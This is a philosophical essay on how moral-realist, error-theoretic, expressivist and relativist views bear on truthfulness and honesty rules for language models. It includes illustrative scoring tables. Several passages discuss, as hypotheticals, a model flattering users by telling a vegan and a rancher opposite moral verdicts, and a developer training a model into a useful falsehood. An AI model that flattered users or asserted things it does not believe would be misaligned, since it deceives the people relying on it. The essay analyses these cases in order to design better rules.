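4. But permissibility is a moral property too, and error theorists think that nothing has any moral properties. So "torturing a child for fun is permissible" is both true and false.

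Some error theorists reject step 2. They compare moral claims with "the present king of France is bald", which many philosophers regard as neither true nor false because there is no such king. Streumer and Wodak doubt the comparison, because torture exists and only the property of wrongness doesn't. A closer parallel is "Barack Obama has supernatural powers", which is false and whose negation is true.

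They reject step 3 instead. Suppose some people classify every house as spiritually pure or impure. Someone who thinks this is nonsense will deny that a given house is impure without concluding that it is pure. Similarly, a stone is neither mortal nor immortal.

Hamer (2026), in *Permissibility and Justifying Reasons in the Formal Objection to Moral Error Theory*, keeps step 3 by separating two senses of "permissible". In the weak sense, an act is permissible if there is no reason against it, as with pouring some coffee. In the other sense, an act is permissible if something justifies it when it would otherwise be forbidden, as with killing in self-defence. An error theorist can accept that torture is permissible in the weak sense, because she thinks no moral reason forbids anything. She can also accept that torture is impermissible in a weak sense, because she thinks no moral reason justifies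 anything either.

| Reply to the objection | "Torture is impermissible" | "Torture is not impermissible" | "Torture is permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject step 2 | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |
| Reject step 3 (Streumer and Wodak) | False | True | False |
| Separate two senses (Hamer) | True only if it means that nothing justifies torture | True only if it means that nothing forbids torture | True only if it means that nothing forbids torture |

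If Streumer and Wodak are right, a strict rule would forbid a model to say that torture is wrong and allow it to say that torture is not wrong. Almost any listener would take the permitted sentence as approval. The model could add that torture isn't permissible either, but few users would follow the point. Evans and colleagues distinguish the narrow aim of avoiding falsehoods from "broad" truthfulness, which also rules out misleading people with true statements. They focus on the narrow aim because it is easier to specify, but a developer who accepted error theory would need something closer to the broad one. Hamer's distinction also provides a safer sentence, "nothing justifies torturing a child for fun", which an error theorist can accept and most people will hear as a condemnation.

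### What error theorists advise speakers to do

*The ‘Now What’ Problem for Error Theory* describes a character, Errol, who has just finished a dissertation defending error theory. His friend Rachel, watching a news report about a serial killer, asks him to agree that it is awful. Error theorists disagree about how he should answer, and the same problem arises when a user asks a model about torture.

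Abolitionists think we should drop moral talk, as chemists dropped talk of phlogiston, a substance they once believed was released in burning. A model trained this way would describe the child's pain and the lasting damage, and report that nearly everyone condemns such acts, but it would never call them wrong. Its answers would satisfy the truthfulness rule, but they would probably alarm users, as Errol would alarm Rachel if he said only that he hates serial killers. One objection to abolitionism is that people may be psychologically unable to stop thinking in moral terms. This matters less for a model, since developers have a good deal of control over its vocabulary.

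The error theorist Richard Joyce recommends fictionalism, on which we would go on making moral claims but treat them as we treat a story instead of believing them. In *Moral Fictionalism*, he argues that the falsehoods of morality are too useful to throw away. A Sherlock Holmes enthusiast in London can point out where Holmes saw Moriarty without deceiving anyone. A truthfulness rule can exempt lines in a story, but only if listeners know they are hearing one, and a fictionalist model would use the same words as a realist to tell a user that torture is wrong. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Error theory and fictionalism*, the philosopher Mark Kalderon thinks ordinary moral talk already aims at something other than truth. If he is right, users wouldn't be deceived. But Joyce is proposing a change in how we speak, and most users wouldn't know the model had adopted it.

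Jonas Olson thinks that error theorists should keep their moral beliefs in everyday life and attend to error theory only in settings like the seminar room. A model could similarly tell most users that torture is wrong and tell a philosophy student that no moral claim is true. One objection is that Olson is recommending contradictory beliefs. A developer who trained a model to believe a useful falsehood would also be deliberately causing strategic delusion, and the model would still fail a truthfulness check.

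*The 'Now What' Problem for Error Theory* favors keeping moral words and changing what we mean by them. Errol can tell Rachel that the killer is awful and mean that he strongly disapproves of him. Rachel will take him to mean more, so the paper accepts that he is somewhat deceptive. But she mainly wants to know whether he shares her revulsion, and he does. The paper compares him to Steve, who is on a scavenger hunt for shapes with four equal sides. His partner can't tell rhombuses from squares, so Steve points to a rhombus and calls it a square. This helps them both, but an evaluator would still have to mark Steve's statement as false.

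A developer could reduce the deception by publishing what its model means by "wrong", though few users would read the definition. *Sorting Out Solutions to the Now-What Problem* argues that replacing moral beliefs with attitudes or with beliefs about non-moral facts is not a real alternative to abolitionism. Users would still notice a difference between the two approaches, because an abolitionist model would never say "wrong".

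A model can also state the new meaning in the sentence itself. In *The Myth of Morality*, Joyce describes an explorer who doesn't believe in the Polynesian notion of *tapu*, a kind of spiritual uncleanliness. The explorer can still call something tapu if this is short for "the islanders consider it tapu." A model that gave the long version, saying that a society considers torture wrong, would speak truthfully even if error theory is correct, but it would not tell the user whether torture is wrong.

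### Why be truthful if nothing is wrong?

If error theory is correct, developers also have no moral duty to build truthful models. They can still have reasons to build them, based on what they and their users want. Most of the case that Evans and colleagues make for truthful AI still works as an appeal to those wants, since they expect truthful AI to protect people from deception, reduce fraud and make AI systems worth trusting.

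A rule that rests on people's goals may have exceptions where following it would frustrate those goals. People want accurate medical information because they want to be healthy, but few want a model to stop condemning torture. Elliott and Isserow conclude that, given plausible assumptions about what people want, an ordinary person probably shouldn't learn whether moral nihilism is true, even if she has the chance. A developer might therefore exempt moral claims from the rule. But the same reasoning could excuse comforting falsehoods about religion or a user's talents, and users would then no longer know which statements to trust.

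IAI's *What If There's Nothing You Should Do?* argues that the best arguments for error theory extend to all normative judgments, including judgments about reasons for belief. If so, it is never true that a developer should build a truthful model, even if she wants one. A less sweeping error theorist can resist the extension to reasons for belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who thinks reasons for action depend on our goals doesn't obviously have to think the same about reasons for belief.

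### Whose standpoint counts

Relativists, subjectivists and constructivists think some moral claims are true, so they can apply a truthfulness rule to moral claims. But evaluators need to know whose standpoint to use before they can check whether "eating meat is wrong" is true.

If moral claims are true relative to the user's standpoint, a model can tell a vegan that eating meat is wrong, tell a rancher that it isn't, and be truthful both times. The rule would then do little to stop a model from flattering people. It would do more if a standpoint consisted of someone's deeper standards, since a rancher who thinks that avoidable cruelty is wrong might be mistaken about what this implies for his farm. But if a user's deepest standards favored torturing children, a model could still truthfully tell him that it was fine.

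Subjectivists think that a moral claim reports the speaker's own attitude. On this view, a model that says "eating meat is wrong" speaks truly only if it disapproves of eating meat, assuming it has attitudes at all. Evaluators would then have to find out what is going on inside the model, which a truthfulness rule was meant to avoid. Training could also make the model's moral statements true by changing its attitudes. The argument that strategic delusion cannot fool a truthfulness check therefore fails, because there is no further fact about which the attitude could be mistaken. Similarly, if the developer's values set the standard, the developer could make the model's statements true by revising those values.

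A culture's standards are harder for one company to change, and surveys can measure them. But a user may belong to several cultures, and a model often talks to people from different cultures. An old objection is also that this view makes every moral reformer wrong by definition. Someone who condemned slavery in a society that accepted it would have been stating a falsehood, and a truthful model in that society would have had to contradict her.

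Constructivists can instead appeal to what suitably informed and careful reasoners would agree on. If such reasoners would all reach the same verdict about meat, the sentence has the same truth value for the vegan and the rancher. Everyone alive could be mistaken about it, and no developer could make it true by retraining a model. Such a constructivist would apply the rule almost exactly as a realist does. But it is hard to define these ideal reasoners without assuming the moral conclusions one hopes to reach. And if ideal reasoners with different starting points would disagree, the view becomes a form of relativism.

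So the rule depends most on whether the truth of a moral sentence varies with the speaker or the listener. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a separate question from whether moral facts are objective, and a developer could answer it without becoming a realist.

### Weighing the possible readings

Listeners may not know which standpoint a model's moral claim is relative to, or may assume that it isn't relative to any. Evans and colleagues suggest a way to score ambiguous statements. For example, "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest in volume. Evaluators would score each reading's accuracy from 0 to 1, weight each score by how likely listeners are to understand the statement that way, and add up the weighted scores.

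The following example applies this to moral claims, with invented numbers. A model is talking to someone in a ranching community, and its developer has trained it to oppose eating meat. The evaluators have no idea whether ideal reasoners would condemn eating meat, so they score that reading at 0.5. A realist evaluator is equally unsure about the objective reading and also scores it at 0.5, while an anti-realist scores it at 0.

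| How listeners take "wrong" | Weight | Meat: realist's score | Meat: anti-realist's score | Torture: realist's score | Torture: anti-realist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong whatever anyone thinks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong by the user's community's standards | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong by the developer's standards | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong according to ideal reasoners | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
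| **Weighted total** | **1** | **0.45** | **0.20** | **1.00** | **0.50** |

If the rule required a score of at least 0.4, the realist would let the model make both statements, and the anti-realist would allow only the one about torture. At a threshold of 0.6, the realist would allow only the torture statement, and the anti-realist would allow neither. The two evaluators differ only over the objective reading, so their disagreement matters less if fewer listeners understand moral claims that way. If the weight of that reading fell to 0.1 and the other weights rose to make up the difference, the anti-realist's score for the torture statement would be 0.9.

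Nobody knows the real weights. Psychologists have tried to test whether ordinary people regard morality as objective, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many of these studies seem to measure instead whether people think moral truths are the same for everyone.

The method also helps with "torturing a child for fun is not wrong". Suppose that 95% of listeners take this to mean that torture is acceptable and 5% take it to mean that nothing is right or wrong. An error theorist would score the first reading 0 and the second 1, for a weighted total of 0.05, so the model could not say it. In a metaethics seminar the weights might be reversed, and the model could say it. This assumes that evaluators count what a sentence implies among its readings. They probably should, since Evans and colleagues suggest weighting a reading by how strongly listeners expect the system, if asked,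 to confirm that it meant that.

However, a total score of 0.5 may mean either that evaluators are unsure whether a claim is true or that half the audience will understand it to mean something false. In the second case, the model should say which meaning it intends, because sounding less confident would not remove the ambiguity.

### Acting as if realism were true

A developer might hope to avoid these problems by acting as if realism were true. In *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, Ross (2006) argues that when deciding what to do, we should set aside any theory on which no action is better or worse than any other, however probable that theory is. Such a theory gives us no reason to choose one option over another, so only the remaining theories can guide the choice.

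Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that realism is true and a 95% chance that nothing matters. If realism is true, training a model to condemn torture is 100 units of value better than not doing so. If nothing matters, neither option is better. The expected advantage of the training is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0 = 5 units, and it would be positive at any probability of realism above zero.

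*The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013) argues that Ross's principle conflicts with more plausible principles of rationality and leads to cycles of preference, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The zero in the calculation is also a problem, because if nothing has value, the difference in value between two options is arguably undefined rather than zero. Adding an undefined quantity to 5 does not give 5, so any credence in nihilism would then make the total undefined.

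The wager also assumes that nothing is at stake if realism is false. Most anti-realists care what happens to children, and they don't think it matters less because its importance depends on their own attitudes. Giving these concerns no weight assumes that only objective value counts, which is what the anti-realist denies. The wager might still persuade someone who wants above all to do what is objectively right. But if she thought realism had a 0.2% chance of being true, she would be ignoring everything she might care about if it is false, which she considers 99.8% likely. And if moral words don't refer to anything, it is unclear what could count as evidence about which actions objective reasons would favor.

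O'Neill (2023), in *A Normativity Wager for Skeptics*, considers people who suspend judgment about whether there are any normative truths. She concludes that normativity wagers wouldn't directly end their scepticism, but that a different wager would motivate them to try to act on whatever normative reasons they might have.

Even a successful wager would give a developer only a reason to act as if realism were true, not evidence that it is. It could support training a model to condemn torture, but it would not make the condemnation more likely to pass a truthfulness check. It would also give her no guidance about eating meat until she had worked out whether it would be wrong if realism were true.

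## Extending the rule if moral claims express attitudes

An error theorist thinks that someone who says "torturing a child for fun is wrong" tries to state a fact and fails, while Ayer thought that she isn't trying to state one. On his view, someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states that you stole the money and shows that she disapproves. Ayer counts "Stealing money is wrong" as neither true nor false because it has no factual part (reprinted in Peped's *Summary*). Philosophers call this early version of expressivism emotivism.

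If Ayer is right, a truthfulness rule applies to only part of what a model says. When a model tells a user that a farm wrongly kept its hens in cages, an evaluator can check only whether the hens were in cages. Whether the model may say a purely moral sentence depends on how the developer words the rule. A ban on falsehoods allows both "torturing a child for fun is wrong" and "torturing a child for fun is fine", because neither sentence is true or false. A rule that every declarative sentence must be true forbids both.

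Evans and colleagues' definition restricts only what a system states, and for Ayer a moral sentence states nothing. A model could therefore condemn eating meat to a vegan and defend it to a rancher without breaking their rule. A developer who wanted to prevent this would need a different rule, such as one against flattery.

### The Frege-Geach problem

The trouble that emotivists have with conditional sentences spreads to moral reasoning. Take this inference:

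1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

Anyone who accepts lines 1 and 2 and rejects line 3 has made a mistake in logic, but an emotivist can't easily say what the mistake is. Uttering line 1 expresses disapproval of lying, but someone can utter line 2 without having anything against lying. If "lying is wrong" gets its meaning from the disapproval it expresses, it seems to mean different things in the two lines. Woods, in *The Frege-Geach Problem*, compares this to arguing that Barclays is a shore because it is a bank and banks are the shores of bodies of water.

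The philosopher Peter Geach pressed the objection in 1965 with a similar inference about tormenting the cat, and insisted that "bad" must mean exactly the same thing each time it occurs. He took the point from the logician Gottlob Frege, who noticed that a sentence can keep its meaning when nobody is asserting it. Treating moral sentences as commands doesn't help much, because "lying is wrong" fits into either half of a conditional, while a command fits only into the second. "If there's beer in the fridge, get me one" makes sense, but "if get me a beer, there's beer" does not.

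This problem matters to developers in practice because models reason in steps. Suppose a model accepts lines 1 and 2 and then tells a user that line 3 is false. A realist evaluator can mark the model down without knowing anything about the ethics of lying, because at least one of its three statements must be false. An emotivist evaluator needs a different reason to mark it down.

Blackburn offered one in 1984. He proposed that someone who utters line 2 expresses an attitude toward a combination of attitudes. If D[x] stands for disapproval of x, the two premises express:

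- Line 1: D[lying]
- Line 2: D[disapproving of lying while not disapproving of getting your brother to lie]

Someone who holds both attitudes but doesn't disapprove of getting her brother to lie has exactly the combination she disapproves of. Blackburn calls this a "fractured sensibility" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies*).

Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, replies that such a person only fails to live up to her own values. But accepting the premises of a valid argument and rejecting its conclusion is a failure of reason, not just a moral lapse. Mark van Roojen objects that the sentence "it is wrong to disapprove of lying while not disapproving of getting your brother to lie" expresses the same attitude as line 2, so replacing line 2 with it should leave the argument valid. It doesn't, since the combination might be wrong only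 because it would upset your mother, and it wouldn't follow that getting your brother to lie is wrong.

In 1988 Blackburn changed the account so that moral sentences express commitments. On this version, someone who accepts line 2 commits herself either to not disapproving of lying or to disapproving of getting her brother to lie, without settling which. Once she also accepts line 1, she is committed to the second. Van Roojen's objection no longer applies, because line 2 no longer expresses disapproval of disapproving.

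The philosopher Allan Gibbard starts instead from complete systems of norms, each of which classifies every possible act as forbidden, permitted or required. Accepting a moral claim means ruling out the systems that conflict with it. The argument about lying involves only four cases.

| System of norms | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids lying and getting your brother to lie | Allows | Allows | Allows |
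| Forbids only lying | Allows | Rules out | Rules out |
| Forbids only getting your brother to lie | Rules out | Allows | Allows |
| Forbids neither | Rules out | Allows | Rules out |

Lines 1 and 2 rule out every system except those in the top row, and line 3 allows all of those. Someone who accepts the premises and denies the conclusion has therefore ruled out every system. To cover sentences that mix morals and facts, Gibbard pairs each system with a way the world might be. "If caged hens suffer, eating their eggs is wrong" then rules out every pair in which caged hens suffer and the norms permit eating their eggs.

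Denials have turned out to be harder to explain than conditionals. Fred may believe that eating meat is not wrong, or he may have no view about it. He doesn't disapprove of eating meat in either case, so disapproval alone can't distinguish them. His denial can't be disapproval of not eating meat either, because then he would think that vegetarians act wrongly. A developer needs the distinction too, since a model with the view that eating meat is permissible should answer a user differently from a model with no view.

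Blackburn adds an attitude of tolerance, which conflicts with disapproval. Mark Schroeder objects that this assumes the conflict without explaining it. In his own proposal, "eating meat is wrong" expresses being for blaming people for eating meat. Fred can then be for *not* blaming them, which differs from not being for blaming them. Being for blaming them and being for not blaming them conflict in the way two inconsistent beliefs do. But to handle sentences that mix morals and facts, Schroeder had to extend the treatment to ordinary beliefs, so that even "grass is green" expresses being for something. He was rather pessimistic about extending it to the rest of language.

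Woods thinks that none of the objections to Blackburn's and Gibbard's approaches is conclusive, but that expressivist theories of meaning are still at an early stage. A developer doesn't have to wait for them to mature. If any of these answers works, an evaluator can penalise a model that accepts lines 1 and 2 and denies line 3, just as a realist would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a realist could use Gibbard's pairs to represent her own moral beliefs, so one test of consistency could work for both realists and expressivists.

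### How a quasi-realist applies the rule

Explaining moral inference is only one part of quasi-realism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* describes as a programme rather than a position. A quasi-realist has to justify one realist way of talking after another.

For the word "true", deflationism provides the main step. Applied to the truthfulness rule, it works as follows:

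1. The model may state "torture is wrong" only if "torture is wrong" is true.
2. "Torture is wrong" is true if and only if torture is wrong.
3. So the model may state "torture is wrong" only if torture is wrong.

The last line doesn't mention truth. To apply it, an evaluator has to decide the moral question of whether torture is wrong. She would think about the victim's pain and terror, not the metaphysical question of whether there is a property of wrongness.

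In *An Ethical Dialogue*, Blackburn considers whether people must give some percentage of their income to charity. If we decide that they must, we think it is true that they must, and "there is no further question of truth". If we can't decide, we shouldn't assert either answer. An evaluator who is undecided about eating meat would therefore mark down a model that confidently took either side. She would do the same under the ban on negligent falsehoods that Evans and colleagues propose.

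Blackburn denies that the evaluator's decision makes the sentence true. Someone who thinks we ought to give at least 10% of our income to charity also thinks that people who disagree are mistaken, and a relativist who says that each side has its own truth is just avoiding the decision. When a quasi-realist says that torture would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, she is condemning torture in that imaginary case too. If she adds that torture is "really" wrong, she signals that she doesn't regard the matter as open to debate.

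The quasi-realist therefore disagrees with the anti-realist in the earlier scoring example, who gave both moral statements 0 when listeners understood "wrong" to mean wrong whatever anyone thinks. If she condemns torture and is undecided about meat, she would score that reading 1 for torture and 0.5 for meat. Her weighted totals would be 1.00 and 0.45, the same as the realist's.

An evaluator who thinks moral claims express attitudes can also use the argument about strategic delusion. If eating meat is wrong, a model that has learned from users' approval to believe otherwise is mistaken. She can say this while treating "eating meat is wrong" as her own moral judgment. Her check is only as good as her moral judgment, but the same is true of a realist evaluator.

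Deflationism alone can't show that moral sentences are truth-apt, as James Dreier demonstrated with an invented word. Suppose people greet Bob by calling out "Bob is hiyo". The sentence is grammatical, and a deflationist can add that "Bob is hiyo" is true if and only if Bob is hiyo. But nobody would know what "if Bob is hiyo, then there is a dingo about" means. So a quasi-realist still needs something like Blackburn's or Gibbard's explanation of what moral sentences contribute to the meaning of longer ones. A developer shouldn't assume that a sentence is truth-apt just because a model can produce it in grammatical English.

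### Stable views and moral error

If nobody could be mistaken about morality, a rule against moral falsehoods would be pointless. Blackburn explains moral error in terms of how a person's outlook could be improved. He admires being informed, sensitive, mature, imaginative and coherent, and he knows that people who lack these qualities form bad opinions. When he worries that one of his own opinions is mistaken, he is worrying that he holds it because he lacks one of these qualities. For example, a person who thinks eating meat is fine might abandon that view if she learned more about farms or imagined an animal's life more vividly.

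Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, argues that this account gives each speaker a strange kind of immunity. He calls a belief stable if no change that the believer would endorse as an improvement would lead her to abandon it. His argument then runs roughly like this:

1. On the quasi-realist's account, my moral belief is mistaken only if some improvement would lead me to give it up.
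2. If the belief is stable, no improvement would lead me to give it up.
3. So none of my stable moral beliefs is mistaken.
4. Other people's stable moral beliefs can be mistaken, because I don't have to accept the standards they started from.

Every quasi-realist can reason this way about herself, so each would see herself as immune to error, though everyone else would see her as fallible. Blackburn had said that exempting oneself from error would be "unpardonably smug", but Egan thinks Blackburn's own account leads to this. Parfit and the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon have endorsed versions of the objection.

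Blackburn replies that Egan conflates a change that *is* an improvement with one that the believer would *regard* as an improvement. Egan defines stability by the believer's own standards, which may be poor. A belief could survive every change she would regard as an improvement and still not survive a real one. So line 2 doesn't follow from the definition.

In *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, Ridge (2015) agrees with this reply but considers it incomplete, because Blackburn never says exactly what state of mind "I might be mistaken" expresses. On Ridge's account, to say that something might be so is roughly to say that any acceptable standard for forming beliefs would permit believing it, given the evidence. Someone can therefore think she might be mistaken while also thinking that no improvement would change her mind. Ridge argues that Egan confuses what could happen with what would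 happen. Other expressivists accept that nobody can coherently think she is fundamentally mistaken, but deny that this is a defect.

The dispute affects how a developer interprets tests of a model's moral views. Suppose she challenges a model's view that eating meat is fine. She gives it reports from farms, the best opposing arguments and time to reconsider, and the view survives everything the model counts as an improvement. If models have beliefs, this one is stable. The developer can still think it is mistaken, since she doesn't have to share the model's idea of improvement. For example, training may have taught the model to dismiss every description of animal suffering as sentimental, in which case the view survives only because the model's standards are bad.

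Egan's objection has more force when a user asks the model whether it might be wrong. A model that followed the account he attacks would reply that its own stable views can't be mistaken, but that a rival company's equally stable model might be wrong about the same question. No sensible developer would train a model to say this. Blackburn's reply supports a better answer, that the model's views may be mistaken because its standards for revising them may be poor. A realist would reward the same answer but explain it by saying that the moral facts may differ from what the model believes.

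Ridge also points out that a "course" of improvements can mean changes the believer would approve of now, or changes she would approve of as each one occurs. The difference matters for a model that its developer retrains repeatedly, because the model might approve of each change as it occurs and still end up with views it would have condemned by its original standards. The proposed experiment in which a model revises itself until further changes make little difference could end this way, so neither a realist nor a quasi-realist should assume that the final views are true.

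### Creeping minimalism

Deflationism, also called minimalism, tends to spread from truth to other notions. If "it is true that torture is wrong" adds nothing to "torture is wrong", then arguably "it is a fact that torture is wrong" and "torture has the property of being wrong" add nothing either. A quasi-realist can go on to say that people believe torture is wrong and that their beliefs represent it correctly. If she can say all this, she accepts every clause in the usual definition of moral realism and seems to have become a realist. Dreier named this the problem of creeping minimalism in 2004.

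Schwarz discusses a claim from the American philosopher David Lewis that perhaps only a realist would accept: there are properties we can detect and that inevitably make us favor or oppose whatever has them. But Schwarz reads Lewis as assuming that Blackburn wants the right to say things like this too. If so, the claim doesn't distinguish the realist from Blackburn.

Dreier looks for the difference between realism and expressivism in how each explains moral thought. Suppose we ask what makes Ann's belief the belief that torture is wrong. A realist will say that Ann stands in some relation to wrongness, perhaps because the property regulates her use of the word. An expressivist will say that Ann disapproves of torture, or plans to avoid it and to blame people who do it. This explanation doesn't mention wrongness. Both can still say that Ann's belief is true and represents a fact, since on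 the deflationist's view saying so adds nothing substantial to the claim that torture is wrong.

Dreier's answer faces a difficulty because error theorists, who aren't expressivists, also can't cite real wrongness to explain Ann's belief. Simpson (2017), in *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism*, thinks the answer is almost correct and that examining its faults leads to a better one.

If Dreier is even roughly right, realists and quasi-realists differ over a question that matters for training: whether moral facts help explain what people write about morality, as a battle helps explain why books give its date. A Cornell realist can say that they do. A quasi-realist explains the writing by what people suffered and how they felt about it. But Enoch, a non-naturalist realist, also thinks that moral facts cause nothing, so non-naturalists like him agree with quasi-realists on this question.

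### Truth that varies with the subject

Wright wants to avoid both expressivism and realism. He argues that moral opinions have to survive appraisal by refined and complicated standards, and that moral sentences can be negated and used in conditionals like any others. In his view, this is enough to make them capable of being true or false. But he rejects deflationism, because he thinks truth is a real property and a statement can meet our standards of justification without being true.

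He proposes that truth is a single concept whose basis varies with the subject, and compares it with identity. Whatever we are talking about, everything is identical with itself, and identical things share all their properties. But a table is arguably the same one as yesterday because it has followed a continuous path through space and time, while two lines have the same direction because they are parallel. Similarly, some principles about truth hold for every subject: to assert something is to present it as true, every truth-apt claim has a truth-apt negation, and truth doesn't come in degrees. What makes a claim true may still differ between physics and ethics.

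Wright's example at one extreme is comedy, where it makes no sense to suppose that a situation is funny if humans could not, even in principle, find it funny. In science, many people accept that even the best possible methods might miss the truth. Someone who thinks moral truth depends on God's will, or on consequences too complex to calculate, will group ethics with science. Wright reports that many would place it nearer comedy, because they doubt that a moral truth could escape every receptive and careful thinker. Moral truth might then consist in what he calls superassertibility. A claim is superassertible if some investigation would justify it and no further investigation would undermine that justification.

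On this view, a truthfulness rule covers moral claims, but it could give unusual results on questions such as whether it is wrong to eat meat. Wright says we hesitate to call either opinion true when a disagreement about what is funny can't be settled even in principle. If careful thinkers would disagree about eating meat however long they investigated, an evaluator who treated moral claims the same way would not let a language model assert either side. Most realists would say one side is right anyway, and Blackburn would say we still have to make up our own minds.

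Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, ask a related question: whether standards of truthfulness for chatbots might vary with the subject and the norms of the conversation. They sort utterances by what speakers do with them. An assertive such as "it's raining" describes the world and is true if it matches how things are. A directive such as "seek out therapy immediately" is meant to get the listener to act, and they evaluate it by whether it relates means to ends accurately and fits the listener's wants or needs. They also include expressives, which convey a psychological state of the speaker.

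A developer who used this scheme would have to decide how to classify "eating meat is wrong." If it is an assertive, the truthfulness rule applies. If it is a directive, it might suit a listener who already wants to avoid harming animals but not a rancher, so the model could give them different answers. If it is an expressive, the developer would have to ask whether the model has any attitude to express. The Frege-Geach problem also applies, because a user can put the same words into a conditional, where they direct nobody and express no disapproval. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count a directive as correct only if the listener has reason to pursue its goal, so even if the developer classified moral claims as directives, evaluators would still have to judge what people have reason to do.

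### Where a realist and a quasi-realist would still differ

If a realist and a quasi-realist share the same moral views, they will write the same example answers about torture and meat and give the model the same scores. They may still act differently in these cases:

1. Several models that learned from separate sources agree that eating meat is wrong. A naturalist realist can treat this as evidence, much as she would treat matching measurements. A quasi-realist will give the agreement weight only if she approves of how the models, and the people they learned from, formed their opinions.
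2. A very capable model concludes that whistling is gravely wrong, for reasons that no careful person can come to appreciate. A realist with independent evidence of the model's reliability might let the statement stand, since moral facts could be beyond us. A quasi-realist can admit that human sensibilities have defects, but to score the statement as true she would have to turn against whistling herself, and she has no reason that she can understand for doing so.
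3. A user asks whether wrongness is part of what explains our moral beliefs. A Cornell realist would reward "yes" and a quasi-realist would reward "no". Since philosophers are divided, both would do better to reward an answer that describes the dispute.
4. A model gives correct verdicts about cruelty and then helps users to be cruel. A realist can say that it knows what is wrong and doesn't care. A quasi-realist thinks that moral judgment is practical from the start, so she will suspect that the model has only learned what other people call wrong. Both would give its statements full marks for truthfulness, but the quasi-realist would want to see how the model behaves before she agreed that it had a moral view.

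## Training for honesty: what makes a model's moral statement sincere

A developer who can't decide whether "eating meat is wrong" can be true might train for honesty instead. That requires the model to say what it believes, but doesn't require her to decide whether eating meat is wrong. Unless the model is a relativist, it still can't honestly condemn eating meat to a vegan and defend it to a rancher. A ban on falsehoods would allow both statements under Ayer's theory, which holds that moral statements are neither true nor false.

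To train a model to make sincere moral statements, a developer has to know what it would mean for the model to believe that eating meat is wrong. Realists and expressivists disagree about what state of mind a moral statement expresses, and a model may have neither of the states they propose.

### What the speaker has to have

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves may be true. The usual explanation is that people who assert something represent themselves as believing it, so the second half clashes with what the first half conveyed. "Torturing a child for fun is wrong, but I don't believe that it is" is absurd in the same way.

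Suppose someone says, "Torturing a child for fun is wrong, but I have nothing against it." An expressivist will think the two halves clash, because the first expresses the disapproval that the second denies. Many realists will think the speaker is monstrous but sincere, since he may believe that torture is wrong and not care. For these realists, a sincere moral statement requires a belief, while for expressivists it requires an attitude or a plan. Quasi-realists will call the attitude a belief, but they would look for the same thing in a model as other expressivists.

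Error theorists agree with realists that a moral statement is sincere only if the speaker believes it. An honesty rule would therefore stop a model that accepted error theory from calling torture wrong, even if error theory is mistaken and torture really is wrong.

In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models on Moore's paradox. They gave the models sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" and asked whether the speaker, Robin, made sense. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. When Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 40 percentage points, or 53 if the models reasoned before answering. So for most of the models, the answer depended on whether she was asserting anything.

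Zheng and colleagues also asked the models what they would say in various states of belief and evidence, and separately what state a speaker must be in to say each thing. The two sets of answers were inconsistent. The models' written reasoning suggests that they were recalling a rule about Moore's paradox, and some named Moore in more than 89% of cases. A model can evidently know that assertion requires belief without using this to work out what a speaker believes.

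### Whether a model can assert anything

*Chatting with Bots* (2024) discusses a more basic doubt, the "attitudes objection". On this view, asserting something requires at least a capacity to believe or disbelieve it, and arguably the right intentions, which chatbots seem to lack. If this is correct, a model that outputs "torture is wrong" is neither sincere nor insincere.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words in general depend on speakers' intentions for their meaning, and that language models don't have the intentions required. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, for example, her intention settles whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. One reply is that models borrow meanings from the rest of us, just as people can talk about Aristotle without having met him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer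 that even a speaker who borrows a meaning depends on what somebody else intended.

Their argument challenges truthfulness as well as honesty, since a meaningless sentence can't be true. But they accept that people can acquire true beliefs, and even knowledge, from model outputs. A developer could therefore keep a truthfulness rule by scoring what readers will take a sentence to mean, as Evans and colleagues suggest for ambiguous statements. This doesn't work for honesty, which depends on what the model believes, because a reader's interpretation can't give the model a belief.

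Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are wary, with some exceptions, of letting models make statements that express a psychological state, because evaluating such statements seems to require that the model have a mind. If expressivism is correct, their caution applies to every moral statement, including a condemnation of torture. A realist can be less cautious if she thinks a model could have beliefs without feelings.

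### Reasoning about morality and having moral views

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, asks when an AI system would have an ethics of its own, rather than one that its designers had given it. Lu proposes three conditions:

1. **Moral reasoning:** the system can derive the principles it should follow, as well as apply principles that someone supplies.
2. **Moral intentionality:** it intends to do what is right and avoid what is wrong, according to principles it has reached by its own reasoning.
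3. **Moral reflection:** it examines its moral framework critically and revises it when it finds inconsistencies.

These conditions concern what a system can do, so it could meet them without consciousness or human-like beliefs and feelings. Lu compares Deep Blue with AlphaGo. Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions and scoring them with rules people had designed, and observers didn't credit it with insight. AlphaGo and its successors learned to play Go partly from their own games and found strategies that professionals later studied. Lu thinks it is hard to deny that AlphaGo understands Go in some practical sense.

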